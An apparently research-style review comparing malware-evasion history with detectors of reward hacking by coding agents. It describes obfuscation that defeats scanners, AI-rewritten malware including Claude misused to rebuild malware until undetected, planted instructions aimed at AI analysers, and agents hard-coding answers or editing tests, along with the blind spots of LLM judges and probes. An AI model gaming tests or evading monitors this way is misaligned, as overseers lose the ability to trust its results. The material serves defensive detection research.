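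The same response recurred with fixed strings, decryption routines and constant virus bodies. This is good evidence that some adversaries will change whatever a detector relies on if they can, but not of how many will. In 1997 Nachenberg still described polymorphic viruses as a small minority, although they took up a disproportionate amount of researchers' time. Viruses also changed for reasons other than evasion. In *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, the abstract of a later talk, Nachenberg gives new computing platforms as the other main source of new threats.

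### How many files, and how long they escape

Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company's systems found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. AV-TEST's *Malware* page lists over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs a day, but AV-TEST published the same figure in July 2022, so it isn't a fresh count. AV-TEST's collection of Windows samples grew from 920 million to 995 million between 2024 and 2025, according to PresseBox. If that growth took one year, it averaged about 205,000 samples a day.

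These totals count files, so a thousand copies of one polymorphic virus can count as a thousand new samples. The number of distinct kinds of malware is much smaller. Joyce and colleagues collected 1.6 million malicious files over 64 weeks, after removing near-duplicates within each week. They assigned most of them to 6,787 families. Twelve families accounted for 34% of all the malicious files, while 3,124 families had five files or fewer. A rule that recognises a whole large family can therefore detect many files. A hash of one file may soon be useless, since many samples are active for only a short time, according to AV-TEST.

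How long a new threat escapes detection depends on whether defenders lack knowledge of the flaw it exploits or only a signature for the malware. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec used data from 11 million computers to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. eWeek reported that in their 2012 paper, the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, 312 days on average. These figures measure how long the flaws stayed secret, not how long a company needed to write a signature once it had a sample of the malware.

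*EMBER2024* includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products detected each one. The exact delay is unknown, and the set doesn't give a miss rate, because Joyce and colleagues capped the number of ordinary files they took each week. The set also leaves out the best-hidden malware, because the dataset labels a file benign if no product detected it even on the later scan.

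The classifier did worse on these files. Its AUC was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.954 on the challenge set, so it ranked a benign file above a malicious one about 15 times as often. AUC doesn't reflect how rare malicious files are, so Joyce and colleagues prefer PR AUC here, which summarises what share of the flags are correct as the detector catches more of the malware. The classifier's PR AUC on the challenge set was 0.57.

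Another test by Joyce and colleagues suggests that files which have already got past other detectors are harder to catch than files which are only unfamiliar, so newness alone doesn't explain the low score. The test used 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, and the classifier's PR AUC was 0.90. Both tests used the same 303,000 benign files, and PR AUC usually falls when malicious files are rarer, so the smaller set of new families should have scored lower. The sets may also differ in other ways, such as their mix of file formats.

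A developer who tests a shortcut rule only on shortcuts that earlier rules caught could make the same mistake as someone who tests a scanner only on ordinary malware. The size of the drop doesn't apply to shortcut rules, though, because it depends on these particular files, features and antivirus products, and an agent in training may change its code quite differently from a malware author.

### What it costs to change an indicator

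Security analysts have tried to rank detectors by how hard they are to evade. David Bianco proposed the best-known ranking, the "Pyramid of Pain", in a 2013 blog post and followed it with *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). The pyramid ranks kinds of indicator, meaning evidence that a defender can use to recognise an attack, from the easiest for an attacker to change to the hardest.

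| Indicator | What the adversary must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| Hash of a file | Change any bit of the file |
| Internet address | Switch to another address |
| Domain name | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces left on the network or computer | Work out which trace gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild the tool |
| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
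| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |

Signatures appear at more than one level of the pyramid. Bianco describes hashes as the most accurate indicators, but so easy to change that they often aren't worth tracking. Antivirus signatures and YARA rules that still match after moderate changes belong near the top, at the level of tools. The ranking is a practitioner's judgement, and Bianco doesn't quantify how hard indicators at each level are to change. In terms of Hochberg's model, moving up the pyramid raises c, the cost of concealment.

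*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for scoring individual detection rules in this way, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at the non-profit MITRE first released in 2023. The paper calls a rule accurate if it has few false alarms and misses today, and robust if it stays accurate as adversaries find new ways to carry out the same technique. To build a robust rule, the defender first looks for "spanning sets", groups of observations that the technique will trigger however the adversary carries it out. The defender then picks the sets most specific to malicious behaviour and adds exceptions to reduce false alarms. The exceptions should depend on details that are hard for an adversary to alter, because otherwise the adversary can use them to avoid detection.

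Robustness and accuracy can conflict. Held-out tests for coding agents, for example, are harder to evade than a text rule, but they also fail code that contains honest mistakes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave defenders to decide which matters more for a given technique.

### Malware rewritten by language models

The middle of the pyramid depends on how long people take to rebuild their tools, and a language model can do some of that work. In June 2025 Google found PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that could ask Google's Gemini model for new code to evade antivirus software. One version asked Gemini to rewrite the whole script every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says the developer apparently wanted to create a metamorphic script, but the malware was still in development. The version that Google describes in most detail had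 its self-updating function switched off and showed no ability to compromise a device or network.

Parts of PROMPTFLUX also stayed the same from version to version, which gave defenders something to search for. It instructed Gemini to keep the same access key and decoy program in each new version, and it could not change without contacting Gemini. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers found it by searching files on VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The malware's author had been uploading new versions there, probably to see whether scanners detected them.

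Early reports of this kind need to be read with some care. PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that generates its scripts with a language model, was a research prototype from New York University. The security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

Attackers have since used model-written camouflage in real operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless filler code written by a language model. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. Comments in CANFAIL described its filler as unused, which helped analysts recognise its purpose. Google still calls much of this work experimental.

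The clearest case of a full cycle of detection and rewriting is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used its model, Claude, to run much of an operation whose targets included more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. As with a training penalty, the detector's results determined which versions were kept, but here people had set up the process to evade detection.

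Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders. It says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it doesn't report how long either side took.

Attackers who can make new tools more easily don't necessarily change their tactics. In an intrusion on 3 June 2026, an attacker used an AI-written script to map a company's user accounts and computers. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) notes that traditional signatures are ineffective against such a one-off script. The intruder's other tactics were familiar ones, which included logging in remotely with stolen credentials, putting tools in a commonly used Windows folder and copying data out through legitimate cloud services. A detector can recognize that sequence without having seen the script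 before, but the individual steps also occur in ordinary work.

Malware authors have also begun to target language models that analyse files. FRUITSHELL, which Google saw in real operations in 2025, contains written instructions intended to get it past such models. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls such techniques "AI-analysis evasion".

### Why scanners still use signatures

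Scanners still use signatures because most of their work doesn't involve new, carefully hidden threats. White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, judged technology for dealing with known viruses "very successful", while listing unsolved problems with unknown ones. Known malware doesn't disappear when better-hidden kinds appear, and a scanner without signatures would have to analyse it afresh every time.

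Signatures are also quick to check, so a scanner can compare files with stored hashes or strings on every computer it protects. Nachenberg's five minutes of emulation per program would be impractical at that scale. Scanners also need to avoid false alarms, since most of the files they check are clean. Hash matches produce almost none, because two different files almost never share a hash.

A match is also easy to explain because it identifies the string or file that triggered the alarm. It often identifies the exact strain of virus too, which helps the analyst decide how to remove it. Machine-learned classifiers are weaker at this. One that Joyce and colleagues trained to name a malicious file's family was right 68% of the time.

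Even the espionage group that automatically rebuilt its malware saw signatures as a threat. Some of its programs blocked security updates on victims' computers to keep new signatures from reaching them.

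## Controlled tests of signature and behavioural malware detection

The record of deployed scanners shows that malware authors change whatever a scanner relies on. But new malware usually differs from old malware in several ways, including what it does, so the record doesn't show how much rewriting the code alone helps malware evade detection. Researchers can measure this by taking a virus that a scanner already detects, changing only how its code is written, and scanning it again.

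### Rewriting viruses that scanners already knew

Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Command) on four viruses. Two of the viruses, Hare and Chernobyl, had been most widespread in 1996 and 1998, so the companies had had years to study them. Every scanner detected every virus in its original form. The researchers then inserted instructions that do nothing and rearranged the code in the file without changing the order in which it runs. After these changes, no scanner detected any of the viruses. The inserted instructions alone were enough to make Norton miss Chernobyl.

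A company could update its signatures to handle that change by allowing any number of do-nothing instructions between the meaningful ones. The updated signatures would still miss inserted code that does something and then undoes it. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise all such code.

Twelve results are enough to show that simple rewriting sometimes works, but too few to estimate how often. *Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) used a much larger sample, with between 31 and 5,592 variants of each of eight Visual Basic viruses. The variants were made by renaming variables, adding useless code, reordering the code or encoding parts of it. Norton, McAfee and Sophos detected all eight originals. Reordering and encoding caused many more misses than renaming and useless code did, and McAfee still caught almost all the renamed variants.

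The researchers also worked out which lines of a virus each scanner matched. For four of the viruses, the table gives the signature's length as a share of the virus's text, followed by the share of variants that the scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
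| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

Scanners that used the whole text of a virus as its signature missed at least 75% of the variants. Like a file hash, such a signature fails after almost any edit. Shorter signatures generally did better, missing between 5% and 85%.

Norton's signature for Lucky2 was the worst of the short ones. It matched a single line, the one that copies the virus to another file. A virus has to copy itself, so this line was an essential part of it, but the scanner still missed 85% of the variants, presumably because the signature matched the wording of the line and not the act of copying. Some signatures were case-sensitive, although Visual Basic ignores case in its keywords, so changing the case of one letter was enough to hide the virus.

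Christodorescu and Jha recovered these signatures using only the scanners' yes-or-no verdicts, without access to their code. They submitted many versions of a virus, each with a different part encoded, and noted which ones the scanner still flagged. The number of scans needed grows at most with the length of the signature times the logarithm of the length of the virus, so even a long virus needs few scans if its signature is short. A coding agent trained with a penalty for flagged shortcuts also receives a verdict on every attempt, although nobody in that case is trying to reconstruct the detector.

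Text signatures can also raise false alarms on harmless descriptions of a virus. While the two researchers were editing their paper, the antivirus software on one of their computers quarantined the draft because a table in it quoted the signatures.

Ordinary product tests of the period would not have exposed any of these weaknesses. Certification laboratories required a scanner to detect every virus on a current list of those in circulation and at least 90% of other known viruses. Christodorescu and Jha point out that testing on the viruses in circulation does not measure how well a scanner detects rewritten versions. The scanners they tested detected all eight originals, but this predicted very little about how well they detected the variants.

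### Matching what instructions accomplish

The 2003 study also tested a prototype called SAFE as a possible remedy. SAFE is still a pattern detector, but it matches a description of the code instead of its exact bytes.

SAFE first builds a graph of the order in which a program's instructions can run, so rearranging the file without changing the order of execution has no effect. It then labels each step with what it does, such as "assign a value" or "irrelevant". The pattern for a virus is a similar graph with placeholders for registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. SAFE reports a virus if some path through the program matches the pattern and each placeholder stands for the same register throughout.

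Christodorescu and Jha ran SAFE on ten versions of each of the four viruses, including the originals, and it detected them all. It raised no false alarms when they checked each virus against the patterns for the others, or when they checked four ordinary programs. But four programs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary programs would still clear all four one time in sixteen.

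SAFE was also slow. Checking a 9-kilobyte program for one virus took about 7 seconds, and checking a 1-megabyte media player took 16 minutes, not counting the time two commercial analysis tools needed to prepare the program.

The altered viruses differed only in how many do-nothing instructions and jumps they contained, and the researchers had designed SAFE to detect viruses despite both. The test therefore showed that a detector can undo changes its designers expect, but not how well it would work against somebody who had studied it.

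In 2005 Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues took the idea further with semantics-aware detection, which used templates that describe malicious behaviour in general terms. The template for programs that decrypt themselves describes a loop that reads data from one area of memory and writes it to another, and a jump into the area the loop has filled. Because it doesn't specify the instructions, the registers or the method of decryption, a single template can cover many programs, including ones that no analyst has seen.

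A similar template for the faulty median function might describe any path on which the function matches its input to one from the test file and returns a stored answer. It would cover both of the agent's versions, the one with `if` statements and the one that stored the answers differently, as long as the detector could trace the input through the code.

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, asked how hard it would be to evade detectors of this kind. They judged that the 2005 detector could undo the reordering, renaming and insertion in the earlier tests, so they instead replaced fixed values in programs, such as the location of the next piece of code to run or of a stored variable, with calculations. These produce the same values when the program runs, but an analyser can't easily work out the results by reading the code.

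Their tool rewrote finished programs without the source code, so they had to check that it didn't break them. They rewrote 93 standard Linux utilities, which then passed all 210 checks in the utilities' own test script. They also rewrote the 774 programs in a Linux computer's main program folder, and 11 crashed.

The detection test used three worms, two variants of MyDoom and one of Klez. Before the worms were rewritten, four commercial scanners each detected all three. Afterwards, Kaspersky and Ikarus detected none, while McAfee and AntiVir detected two each, so detections fell from 12 to 4 out of 12.

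A more advanced detector did worse, detecting all three worms before rewriting and none afterwards. It used model checking, which tests whether any of a program's possible paths fits a logical description. Here the description was of a program that gets the name of its own file from Windows and then copies that file.

Moser and colleagues examined why by switching off parts of the rewriting. With everything on, the disassembler, which turns a program's bytes back into instructions, could not follow the code and produced mostly errors. With the changes to the program's jumps and calls switched off, the disassembler worked correctly, but the detector still could not identify which Windows functions the worm was calling. Even if it had identified them, it could not have confirmed that the name the worm requested was the name of the file it copied. The worms still copied themselves and still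 fitted the description, but the detector could no longer establish this from the code.

Moser and colleagues did not run the 2005 detector, but they argued that it would fail for similar reasons, since it relied on the same disassembler and had to connect the memory a program writes to with the place it jumps to next. Their argument is plausible but is weaker evidence than the test on the three worms.

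The four detections that survived the rewriting came from cruder methods. McAfee's signature matched data stored in the worms, which the rewriting had left unchanged, and AntiVir's matched a mixture of data and code. When the researchers overwrote the data that McAfee's signature matched, the scanner missed the original worms as well as the rewritten ones. A simple signature can therefore outlast a sophisticated one if it depends on something the attacker hasn't thought to change. This advantage lasts only until the attacker finds out what the signature matches, and the earlier tests on Visual Basic viruses had shown that this is easy to do.

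Rewriting made the Linux programs' code 237% larger on average and slowed programs that do heavy computation by about 50%. Moser and colleagues doubted that the extra size or the slowdown would deter a malware author, whose program runs on somebody else's computer. Building the rewriting tool was the larger burden, but an attacker has to build it only once and can then rewrite any number of programs. In Hochberg's model, where c is the cost of concealing each attempt, semantic detection might raise c a great deal for the first evasion and very little for later ones. The test shows that such evasion was possible in 2007, but the researchers knew of no malware that used these techniques at the time.

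They also built a stronger version in which finding a hidden value exactly requires solving a satisfiability problem, the kind of problem Spinellis used in his proof. The simpler calculations were already enough to defeat the detector, so evasion didn't require this version. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but that doesn't guarantee that each particular problem is hard to solve.

Moser and colleagues warned that treating heavily disguised code as suspicious in itself would raise false alarms, because software companies also disguise their code to protect it from copying. They preferred to run the program. The processor has to calculate a hidden value before the program can continue, however complicated the calculation is, so a detector that watches the program run can see the result.

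### Learning what normal behaviour looks like

Work on detectors of that kind began well before these tests. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took inspiration from the immune system, which can react to foreign material it has never encountered. Their detector learns how a program normally behaves and measures how far a new run departs from that, without storing any examples of attacks.

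It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. A program has to make such calls to do almost anything that affects the rest of the computer. The full list of calls differs from run to run, but Forrest and colleagues found that the order of calls over short stretches is very consistent.

To build a record of normal behaviour, the detector slides a window along the list of calls. For each call, it notes which calls follow one place later, two places later and so on, up to k places. Suppose k is 3 and a normal run consists of these eight calls:

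open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The detector records, among other things, that "open" can have "read" or "getrlimit" one place after it. Now suppose that in a new run the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". The new run contains four pairs that the record lacks, such as "open" immediately followed by another "open". For a run of L calls, the number of pairs to check is

k × (L − (k + 1) ÷ 2),

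which is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 here. Four mismatches out of 18 give a score of 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a complicated email delivery program that attackers had often targeted. They sent 112 messages designed to cover as many normal uses as possible, including long messages, forwarded mail and mail that bounced. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls in handling them, but with windows of six calls the record needed only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that it covered about 0.00005% of all possible patterns. If normal use had produced almost every possible pattern, the detector would have had little left to treat as abnormal. The percentage exaggerates how selective the record is, though, because sendmail could never produce most of those patterns.

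The researchers first compared other ordinary programs with sendmail's record. Between about 5% and 32% of those programs' patterns were abnormal. The method also detected several common attacks on sendmail and on lpr, a printing program, without prior examples of attacks.

Changing the window length considerably changed the results for ps, which lists the programs running on a computer. The share of abnormal patterns was 1.2% with windows of five calls, 8.3% with six and 13.0% with eleven. For a web server, the share stayed between 4.3% and 4.8%. A behavioural detector's performance therefore depends partly on how its designers describe behaviour, even when the programs and recorded calls are the same.

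The sendmail experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The researchers kept sending normal messages and adding any mismatches to the record until none remained, so the procedure itself produced sendmail's score of zero. They also didn't choose a threshold above which a run would count as an attack. In real use, a software update or a new configuration changes what is normal, so the detector has to relearn it. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from everyday use as well as from artificial messages. Even so, other researchers went on to criticise the method for raising too many false alarms.

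A detector that uses a record of normal behaviour can catch new attacks, which a signature cannot, but it also flags harmless programs that do something new. Such false alarms could be harmful with a coding agent, because an unusual solution to a hard problem may be what the developer wants.

The detector was also slow for its time. It checked system calls after the program had finished, at about 1,250 a second, so 1.5 million calls would have taken 20 minutes. To keep the method simple, Forrest and colleagues recorded only the names of the calls, not which file a program opened or what it wrote there. They acknowledged that some attacks might be visible only in those details, and that the method would struggle to detect an intruder who logged in with a stolen password.

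### How evasion moved to behaviour

Malicious programs can also imitate normal behaviour, so a detector that monitors them as they run may still detect nothing unusual. Attackers can disguise a sequence of system calls much as they disguise instructions, by adding pointless calls or reordering independent ones. A detector that looks for one known malicious sequence then misses it. A detector like Forrest's may instead flag the program, because pointless calls can themselves be abnormal.

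Later detectors were designed to describe behaviour in a way that such changes wouldn't affect. Wüchner, Ochoa and Pretschner (2015), in *Robust and Effective Malware Detection through Quantitative Data Flow Graph Metrics*, measured how much data moved between processes, files and network connections, ignoring the exact sequence of calls. If a program copies a 1-megabyte document to a remote computer, the same megabyte moves whether the program sends it in ten pieces or a thousand, and whatever else it does in between. In tests on disguised malware logs, this approach resisted added and reordered calls better than models of raw system calls did, though the result covers only the disguises in those logs. An attacker who knew about the measurement could try to change the data flows instead, perhaps by sending less, which would also mean stealing less, or by moving other data around as cover.

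Systems that follow every piece of data through a running program can recognise malicious behaviour well, but they slow the program down too much for everyday use. In *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host*, Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues designed a detector to be fast enough for users' everyday computers. It uses behaviour graphs, which link a program's actions to one another. The researchers expected behaviour to be harder than code to disguise or randomise, and to stay much the same between versions of the same malware.

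Taint tracking also becomes less reliable when the program's author is an adversary. The technique marks data from a chosen source, such as a password file, and passes the mark on whenever the program copies or uses the data. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, considered it quite robust for protecting honest software from attack, but found several difficulties in applying it to software that might itself be malicious. Unlike an honest programmer, a malware author has a reason to break the chain of marks.

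None of these studies tested signature, semantic and behavioural detectors against the same attacker, but the changes that defeated each kind of detector suggest a rough ranking. An attacker could evade the text signatures by changing the wording or layout of a virus. Evading the model checker took a tool that rewrote whole programs to hide their calls and data. To evade a detector that measures data leaving the computer, an attacker has to change how much data leaves, where it goes or when it goes, and each of these changes may interfere with the theft. A detector tied to something the attacker needs to accomplish is therefore usually harder to evade, but the developer has to run the code and often has to handle more false alarms.

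### Malware that behaves differently under analysis

Running a suspect program reveals its behaviour only if the program behaves as it would on a victim's computer. Security companies usually run suspect files in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can do no harm. Sandboxes, like emulators, have to stop running a program at some point, and virus writers can exploit this with code that only wastes time, as *Analyzing Memory Accesses in Obfuscated x86 Executables* (2005) notes.

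Malware can also check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if it finds them. Improving the detector's rules doesn't help in that case, because there is no malicious behaviour to recognise. A better analyser might still recognise disguised code, which contains the malicious instructions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of malware stays inactive in the sandbox and a behavioural detector catches 95% of the rest. The detector then catches 76% of all malware. Recognising malicious behaviour perfectly would raise that figure only to 80%. Making the sandbox realistic enough to halve the inactive share would raise it to 85.5% without changing the detector. A company that tested the detector only on malware that had been active in its sandbox would measure 95% and overlook the malware that stayed inactive.

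Kolbitsch and colleagues proposed watching programs on users' own computers, which avoids the need for a convincing imitation of one. But the detector then has to recognise an attack early enough to stop it, without noticeably slowing the computer. A false alarm also interrupts the user's work, whereas in a laboratory it only takes up an analyst's time.

The faulty median function resembles environment-sensing malware because it behaves differently in tests than in use, even though it contains no check for a sandbox. Trying a third list reliably exposes it only if the agent couldn't predict which list the developer would choose.

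## Tests of shortcut detectors on fixed collections of agent work

Researchers usually test shortcut detectors much as certification laboratories test virus scanners. They collect runs by coding agents, label each one as honest or as a shortcut, and count the detector's mistakes. Because the runs are already finished, the agents cannot adapt to the detector, which makes the test easier. Even so, detectors differ widely in which shortcuts they miss.

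### Hidden tests, file checks and LLM judges

Gabor and colleagues compared three methods on their 154 contest problems: held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and LLM judges that received the problem and the final code but not the test cases. A person then reviewed every submission that any method flagged. The researchers only spot-checked the rest and assumed they were honest, so a shortcut that every method missed would not count as an error.

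Held-out tests flag a submission that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI produced 14 such submissions in total. Seven were shortcuts, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test. Requiring two hidden failures would have cleared the honest attempts, but it might also have cleared some shortcuts. The method also misses shortcuts that fail the visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers to three well-posed problems, but it covered so few test cases that two of these submissions failed the visible tests.

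The check for changed test files flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI. In five of them, the agent deleted the files after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the test script and removed the time limit. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, although the solution also passed the original script. The check was right every time about whether the files had changed, but none of the changes turned a failing solution into a passing one.

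GPT-5, one of the judges, reviewed 308 submissions from Claude Code and Codex. It wrongly flagged three submissions and missed two shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a miss rate of about 16.7%. The miss rate assumes 12 shortcuts, but their breakdown by agent adds up to 11, which would make it 18%. Because shortcuts were so rare, the three false alarms made up a quarter of GPT-5's 12 flags. GPT-4.1 made one fewer error, a difference too small to be meaningful.

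Both misses and two of the false alarms came from nine problems with faulty tests. For one of the nine, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer, but the test accepts only one pair, so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding it. In each of GPT-5's misses, one of the tests required a wrong answer. The judge had not received the tests, so code written to match that answer looked like an ordinary mistake.

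Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task. LLM judges did substantially worse there on changes to real software projects than on contest problems.

### Labelling 173,561 runs

A dozen shortcuts are too few to show which kinds a detector misses. Jiang and colleagues collected more than 34,000. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns at each contest problem and received the test results after each turn. GPT-5.4 then labelled the runs, given the problem, the original and final tests, a comparison of their syntax trees, the final code, and the results on the visible tests and 12 hidden ones.

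To limit the work, the researchers at first had GPT-5.4 judge only runs that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and they left out very short solutions. They then checked a random sample of 1,000 skipped runs from the setting where the agent could edit the tests, and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution, so the length rule had excluded them. Judging the skipped groups in full added 8,413 shortcuts to the collection. Like a pattern detector, the selection rule had missed a form of cheating that its designers hadn't expected.

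The final labels appear fairly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-5.4's on 95.9% of 107,035 runs from earlier batches. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with the final labels on 97.0% of 305 runs. Five of the annotator's nine disagreements concerned edits to the test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts. The detectors were trained on one set of problems and tested on 40,552 runs from 315 other problems.

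### A detector for one family of shortcut

Three of the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues tested are pattern detectors of the same type and differ only in which file features they use. The table gives the AUC of each in the two settings.

| Features | Agent can edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 features describing changes to the test file | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution, mainly matches with visible inputs and outputs | 0.614 | 0.978 |
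| All 22 features | 0.991 | 0.973 |

The 15 features come from the syntax trees of the test files. They record, for example, how many test cases the agent removed and whether it changed the code that runs them. If the agent can't edit the tests, these features have the same values in every run, so every comparison between runs is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.500. More training examples wouldn't help, because the features contain no information about the solution.

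The other seven features describe the solution, including the share of the visible tests' expected outputs that appear in the code, the number of fixed values it prints, and whether it reads any input. These features distinguish a program that prints stored answers but may miss one submitted with an emptied test file. Each set of features therefore detects one family of shortcut well and the other poorly or not at all.

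Even the 0.988 score depends heavily on the setting. About 98% of the shortcuts there involved changing the test file, and a simple yes-or-no check for any change to that file scored 0.920. The 15-feature classifier was nearly perfect in one setting and useless in the other, but its score averaged over all the problems, 0.816, suggests mediocre performance in both.

LLM judges can have similar blind spots. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether each submission took a shortcut. It scored 0.995 when the tests were read-only but only 0.672 when the agent could edit them, even though the question explicitly mentioned editing the tests so that they check less.

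A detector with a high AUC can still miss many shortcuts when few false alarms are allowed. The 22-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.985, and the best probe that ran during generation had 0.987. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the classifier caught 75% of shortcuts and the probe 92%. The AUC here compares runs on the same problem, while a developer needs one threshold that works across all problems. Adding the classifier's score to those of three probes raised the share caught to 99%, so the text and the model's internal states provided partly different evidence.

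### Why failed attempts matter

Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of training a detector only on shortcuts that worked. They relabelled the runs so that a shortcut counted as a positive example only if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Shortcut attempts that didn't work became negative examples, alongside honest work.

Where the agent could edit the tests, training the detectors to flag only successful shortcuts made them worse than chance at recognising attempts. The AUC for all shortcuts, successful or not, fell from 0.991 to 0.246 for the 22-feature classifier and from 0.946 to 0.331 for the word-frequency classifier. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest runs. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data for this setting had succeeded, so the labels marked thousands of examples of test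 tampering as acceptable.

Another possible explanation was that the detectors had too few examples of successful tampering, since nearly all the successful shortcuts came from the read-only setting. To test this, the researchers trained new probes only on runs where the agent could edit the tests, and gave both versions the same number of positive examples. A probe of the states computed during generation scored 0.94 when its positive examples included failed attempts and 0.44 when they were all successes, so the labels were the main problem. The difference was much smaller with read-only tests, where most shortcuts succeeded.

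A developer could easily make this mistake, because successful shortcuts are the ones that distort test results and attract attention. The resulting detector would miss an agent that is still trying to cheat but hasn't yet succeeded.

### Combining a pattern with two graders

Whether a shortcut succeeded does matter when counting how often an agent has fooled a grader. Hu and colleagues needed such a count to study how shortcuts spread between agents, for example when one agent uses another's code as a reference. Under their combined criterion, a confirmed hack contains a known bypass pattern, passes the ordinary grader and fails the strict one. The pattern identifies which bypass the agent used, and the table shows what each condition rules out.

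| Known pattern | Ordinary grader | Strict grader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Pass | Fail | The bypass produced the pass, so the submission counts as a hack |
| Present | Pass | Pass | The solution works, or hard-codes the answers, and didn't need the bypass |
| Present | Fail | Fail | The agent attempted a bypass, but it failed |
| Absent | Pass | Fail | The strict grader rejected honest work, or the agent used an unknown bypass |

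The rule can still wrongly flag a correct solution that contains a harmless piece of matching code and fails the strict grader for some other reason. It probably misses shortcuts more often than it raises false alarms, because it covers only three bypasses and ignores hard-coded answers. A developer can look for unknown bypasses among submissions that pass the ordinary grader, fail the strict one and match no known pattern. When Hu and colleagues trained agents in this environment, the three known bypasses explained most of the gap between the two graders' pass rates, which suggests that the agents used few unknown ones.

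These conditions make the rule a suitable measure of how often a bypass succeeds but a poor source of training labels, because it treats failed attempts as negatives. The labels that ruined the detectors in the previous experiment did the same.

### Judging runs separately or together

Contest problems give an agent only a few ways to cheat. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between users and coding agents, to test judges on a wider range of shortcuts. In this set, 249 conversations are benign and 268 contain shortcuts from 54 categories. In one of the 268, the agent copies the correct answers to a machine-learning test into its model's predictions. In another, it changes a time limit instead of making slow code faster.

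Claude Code wrote TRACE's conversations from prompts that asked for subtle, realistic hacks. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%. The benign ones were also meant to take some effort to recognise. Because the cases are deliberately difficult, the scores don't show how often a judge would err on ordinary work.

GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each conversation separately and 63% when it judged several together. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the score as a macro F1, which also takes false alarms into account. The F1 score for one class is

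F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false alarms + misses),

and macro F1 is the average of the scores for the hacked and benign classes. On all 517 conversations, a judge that caught 35% of the hacks and raised no false alarms would score 63%. So would one that caught 63% of the hacks and flagged 37% of the benign conversations. Deciding by coin toss would score about 50%. The researchers varied the mixture of cases, so these comparisons are only approximate, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 did very poorly when it judged conversations separately.

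Comparison probably helps because it gives the judge examples of normal work. Judges did better when a group contained a larger share of benign conversations. Stein, Brown and colleagues also note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges which read one record at a time miss failures that are visible only across several. Training often produces several attempts at the same task, so a developer could give a judge the whole group with little extra preparation.

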